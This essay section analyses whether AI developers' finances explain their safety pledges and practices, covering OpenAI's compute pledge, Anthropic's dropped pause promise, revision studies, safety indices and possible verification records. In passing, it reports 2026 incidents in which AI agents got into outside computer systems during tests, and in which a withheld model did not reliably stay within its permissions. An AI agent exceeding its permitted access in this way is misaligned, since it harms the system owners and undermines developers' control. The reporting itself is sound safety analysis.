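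## Do AI developers' safety claims follow the same pattern?

AI developers' finances have so far been a poor predictor of their safety practices. Among the leading American developers, the highest and lowest safety scores both belong to companies that depend on outside capital, and companies with large profits have also weakened their promises to pause development. Competition explains much of what developers did in 2026 at least as well as a shortage of money does. But five companies are too few to test the financial explanation properly, and outsiders cannot check most of the safety work they describe.

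### What the financial explanations predict

The environmental research suggests four ways in which a developer's finances could affect its safety work and its claims.

| Condition | Safety work | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | Falls | Stay the same, so the gap widens |
| Rapid growth under regulators' attention | No clear change | Overstate the work |
| Pressure from investors | No clear change | Leave out what safety costs |
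| Money to spare | Rises, especially under outside pressure | No clear change |

If AI developers follow the same pattern, a shortage of money or rapid growth would lead them to safety-wash, or make their safety work look more substantial than it is. Pressure from investors would lead them to understate that work, much as low profits seem to have led American utilities in competitive markets to understate their emissions cuts.

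These predictions are hard to test on AI developers. None of the leading developers is clearly short of money, so a test of constraint has to rely on partial shortages, such as a shortage of chips. A fast-growing developer may also be trying to impress regulators and investors at the same time, in which case the predictions about its claims conflict.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This safety pledge was unusually specific and potentially expensive.

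The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that the team never received its 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

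Outsiders could not check OpenAI's pledge, and it was vague enough that the company could provide much less computing without breaking it. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number every year. The pledge could mean that safety research would have 20,000 chips for all four years, or that it would get only as much computing as 20,000 chips provide in one year, spread over four years.

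| Year | Total chips | Safety share if it keeps 20,000 chips | Safety share if it gets 5,000 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to what the constraint argument predicts, because the claim stayed in place while the work behind it apparently fell short. But the scarce resource was chips, and more money might not have bought more of them quickly. Leike also complained about the company's priorities, and a company with twice as many chips could have set the same ones.

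A company can break a pledge like this and still have a good overall record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 criteria on public evidence up to the end of 2024. But it failed the criterion on empowering trust and safety teams, which required evidence that a company gave them enough resources or authority. Only Google and the start-up Inflection met that criterion.

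### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangers the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy used to include a promise to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

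A promise to pause could cost a company months of sales, but only if the company has to keep it. Anthropic was still making an operating loss in early 2026, but it could raise money easily, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for why it dropped its promise to pause alone. The decision does not fit the pattern of safety-washing very well either. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause alone, dropping the promise narrowed the gap between what it claimed and what it would do, though it also removed a safeguard. Keeping the promise in print and ignoring it later would have been more misleading.

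Richer companies did much the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Google and Meta, which make large profits from advertising, could have afforded a pause more easily than OpenAI.

Competition explains this better. Suppose a three-month pause costs a developer $2 billion if its rivals pause too, and $10 billion if they carry on and take its customers. Google could pay either sum more easily than OpenAI could, but each would lose five times as much by pausing alone as by pausing with its rivals. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers'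 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together.

Developers might also drop safety promises to avoid being fined for breaking them. A Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model of environmental disclosure, a higher penalty for misleading claims leads some firms to say less. There is little evidence that this explains developers' behavior, however. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found that weakening made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions before the law took effect and 72% in five revisions after it.

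### What developers leave out when they revise a promise

The text of a framework is one of the few things outsiders can check. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. For each important change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Anthropic's February revision made 86 important changes. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that used to apply regardless of what others did. But its account did not fully describe 58 of the 86 changes, and did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five of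 its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest.

Across all developers that explained their revisions, Zhu found that the explanations failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. This fits the prediction about regulators better than the one about investors. If developers were hiding expensive safety work from shareholders, the changes that strengthened commitments should have been harder to find than those that weakened them.

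The result may depend on who reads these documents. Regulators are an important audience for safety frameworks because the European Union and California both attach legal duties to them. Investors pay more attention to other documents, such as the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, which Mowshowitz thinks plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. A developer could overstate its commitments to regulators and understate them to investors. Zhu does not claim that developers meant to hide anything. People summarizing a revision may just be most eager to describe what they added.

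The next table adds up Zhu's counts for six of the developers. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document. The last column also counts new commitments as changes.

| Developer | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened | Changes its own account did not fully identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 94% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 88% | 62% |
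| xAI | 43 | 23 | 65% | Published no account |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 58% | 63% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 46% | 67% |

Weakening made up 82% of the changes at the three developers that depend on outside capital, and 56% at the three that belong to large profitable companies. The difference comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, since xAI's share was slightly lower than Microsoft's, so it is weak evidence that developers with less money of their own weaken their promises more. A developer that starts with many firm promises also has more to weaken, and a dropped example counts as much as a dropped promise to pause. The profitable companies were no more open about what they had changed.

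These counts also rest on judgments that nobody has checked independently. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the initial coding and all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes. Agreement between the models' codes was good on whether a commitment had become weaker but lower on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the shares in the last column are less certain than the rest.

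### Pauses and withheld models

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after disclosing that their AI agents had got into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

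OpenAI went further in September. It paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

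These decisions count against a simple version of the constraint argument. OpenAI had the largest losses of the leading developers and was trying to raise money that month, yet it held back a product. It also announced its pauses, which counts against the prediction that developers keep quiet about the cost of safety when they want money from investors.

How much OpenAI gave up is much less clear. It was already selling an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, so the delay cost it only the revenue the new model would have added. If that was 5% of the roughly $10 billion it earned each quarter, a three-month delay would cost $0.5 billion, which is small beside the quarter's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Releasing the model could have cost more. If release carried a 10% chance of losing $8 billion in lawsuits and cancelled contracts, the expected loss was $0.8 billion, and a company that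 cared only about profit would also have held the model back.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it would give up profit for safety. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, but not whether OpenAI left its chips idle during the pauses or used them for something else. A developer under scrutiny after an incident also has a reason to publicise its caution, whatever its finances.

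Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay seems to fit the slack argument, since Meta can afford to wait with its advertising profits, but OpenAI also held back a model without such profits.

Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If a delay shows that companies can police themselves, a company that opposes a wider slowdown has a reason to describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. That doesn't mean Meta did so. Models run late for many reasons, and outsiders had only Zuckerberg's account of why this one was late.

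### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026).

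Signing cost the companies almost nothing, and all six signed regardless of their finances. A signature therefore does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Hiring an auditor would be stronger evidence of care, particularly if the auditor could examine the developer's computing records and publish its findings without the developer's approval.

The 2023 commitments suggest what to expect from an agreement that nobody enforces. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that the average company had met 53% of the criteria. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model, from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not describe publicly, but the agreement did not require them to show anyone what they had done. The researchers recommend that future commitments include a way to check.

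Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. A non-binding accord did not fill the gap.

### Cash-rich and capital-dependent developers compared

Three independent sets of scores, which measure different things, allow a rough comparison between developers that depend on outside capital and those that belong to profitable companies.

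The Future of Life Institute assesses AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, harm their products have already done, and whistleblower protection. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the pauses. Each company's overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3, where 2 is a C.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "may consider". They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before February 2026. Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their White House commitments.

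| | Safety index | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |

On the safety index, the three developers that depend on outside capital average 1.86, and Google and Meta average 1.67. That difference is far smaller than the gap between Anthropic and xAI. Without xAI, the capital-dependent average would be 2.47, so the result depends largely on one company.

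The larger samples show a similar pattern. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia between 16% and 21%. Five developers that rely on investors scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic). Among the companies that signed the White House commitments, the start-ups and the established companies both averaged a little over 50%. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, had the lowest score, 13.3%. It had signed only five months before evidence collection ended, while the others had had at least 15 months, but its score still does not support the idea that spare money leads to action.

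None of this refutes the slack argument, because these scores depend heavily on what companies write. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that a company had published itself, so companies got no credit for work they hadn't disclosed. A company could also earn full marks for watermarking images and audio even if it made neither. Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, and note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results it had promised in its framework.

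The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct too, but 10 of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A developer could raise its score on any of the three by communicating more and changing nothing else. Disclosure scores in greenwashing research have the same problem, except that here communication is counted as good performance.

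The ranking looks much the same in the part of the index most directly about outcomes, which covers safety benchmarks and reported harm. There Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI and Google a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F. The leaders' scores therefore probably reflect more than better writing. The French developer Mistral, which came last, said the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify.

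The index also reports a gap between reassuring public messages and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Google is rich and the other two need outside money, so this gap does not follow finances either. The reviewers identified it partly by comparing what leaders say about safety with how their companies lobby on safety laws. One criticism, which applied even to the best performers, was that a company can test for a narrow set of dangers and present its product as safer than the alternatives when the difference is marginal for the largest risks. This invites the charge of safety-washing.

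### Other explanations for the differences

Founding missions might explain better than finances why Anthropic and OpenAI both score well while depending on investors. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it began as a safety research lab, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. But an unchanged mission cannot explain why both companies later weakened their promises.

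Recruitment could have a similar effect. Some of the researchers developers most want to hire care a great deal about safety, and a company that neglects it may lose them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A developer might therefore fund safety research partly to attract and keep staff. The research would still be real, but the company would have more reason to fund work that gets published than dull work that doesn't.

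Visibility may explain part of the pattern in the White House scores. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Members are among the best-known developers and attract the most scrutiny. But the forum also publishes advice that helps with such commitments, and companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

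Model capability also affects how much testing a company needs to do. A company whose model can find security flaws in other people's software has more to test than one whose model writes marketing emails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make some of the most capable models and do the most testing. Some of those tests would be unnecessary for a less capable model, so the companies' finances probably don't explain them.

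Competition explains changes over time better than differences between companies. It can explain why four developers weakened their promises to pause, but not why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI.

Five companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. Anthropic and OpenAI have outside investors, a founding mission, famous products and very capable models, so their high scores fit all four explanations equally well. A statistical model with a baseline and four such factors could usually match any five scores perfectly, even random ones.

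Even a perfect result would prove little with only five companies. If finances made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, Google and Meta would still take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the odds of getting it by chance are at most one in twenty, and no ranking of these five companies could meet that threshold. Kim and Lyon, by comparison, had data on 54 utilities.

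Adding more companies helps less than it seems to. The White House commitments covered Salesforce and Adobe as well as OpenAI, but a promise to protect model weights means little at a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

A better approach is to follow each company over time, as Kim and Lyon did, because its access to money can change within a month while its founding mission stays the same. Suppose a fall in the stock market makes it harder for OpenAI to sell shares but doesn't affect Google's advertising profits. If OpenAI then cut its safety work but kept making the same claims, and Google made no such cut, a shortage of money would be a plausible cause. Competition and model capability also change quickly, so several such events would be more convincing than one. Nobody could run this test today, because outsiders have no regular record of how much safety work either company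 does.

### Records that could measure safety effort

Kim and Lyon could test utilities' claims against certified fuel records. AI developers have no equivalent, but several kinds of record could come close.

| Record | Who could confirm it | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for safety | Owners of rented data centres, for the total only | By counting ordinary product work as safety |
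| Full-time safety staff | Auditors with access to the payroll | By renaming teams |
| Time allowed for outside tests | The testers | By allowing plenty of time but little access |
| Spending on safety | Accountants | By charging shared costs to safety |

Computing power is probably the most useful measure because it is expensive and a shortage of it was at the centre of the 2023 case. Developers that rent their chips get bills from another company, so the total is hard to fake. It is harder to divide that total between safety and everything else, because training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A regulator would have to define the categories, then have someone inspect a sample of the jobs that a developer labelled as safety work.

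With such a record, Kim and Lyon's measure, which divides the overstatement by the reported figure, would work for AI developers too. A developer that claimed to spend 20% of its computing on safety but spent 5% would score +75%. One that spent 15% but claimed only 10%, perhaps because its investors disliked the expense, would score −50%. The measure could therefore detect understatement as well as safety-washing, which none of the three scorings can do.

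Companies rarely say how many people work on safety, though this should be the easiest figure to provide. The Future of Life Institute asked developers roughly how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Of the five companies that answered the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams instead. Even an accurate number could mislead, because a large team with too few chips may get little done, as the Superalignment team apparently found.

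One advantage of testing time as a measure is that someone outside the company records it. Two developers in the survey reported that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. OpenAI also reported that outside tests finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model, so any danger to the company itself would have existed before those tests were complete. OpenAI and Google make the final decision on what their own documents include about the tests, which makes the testers' dated records more valuable. However, a long test is not necessarily a good one, and a tester who depends on the developer for payment may hesitate to complain.

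Audited spending would be the closest match to the fuel filings, because accountants already check how much companies spend. But "research and development" in a company's accounts can cover anything from safety testing to making a chatbot faster. The sums companies announce can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with protecting society against risks from AI as a core focus. The $1 billion also covers other causes, so it does not show how much will go to safety, and it does not show what the company itself spends.

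A new Illinois law requires independent audits, which could supply some of these figures if auditors examine what a developer did as well as whether it followed its own framework. The figures would all measure effort rather than safety. Burning a tonne of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon, but running a thousand chips for a year on safety research may produce a method that makes every later model safer, or it may produce no useful result.
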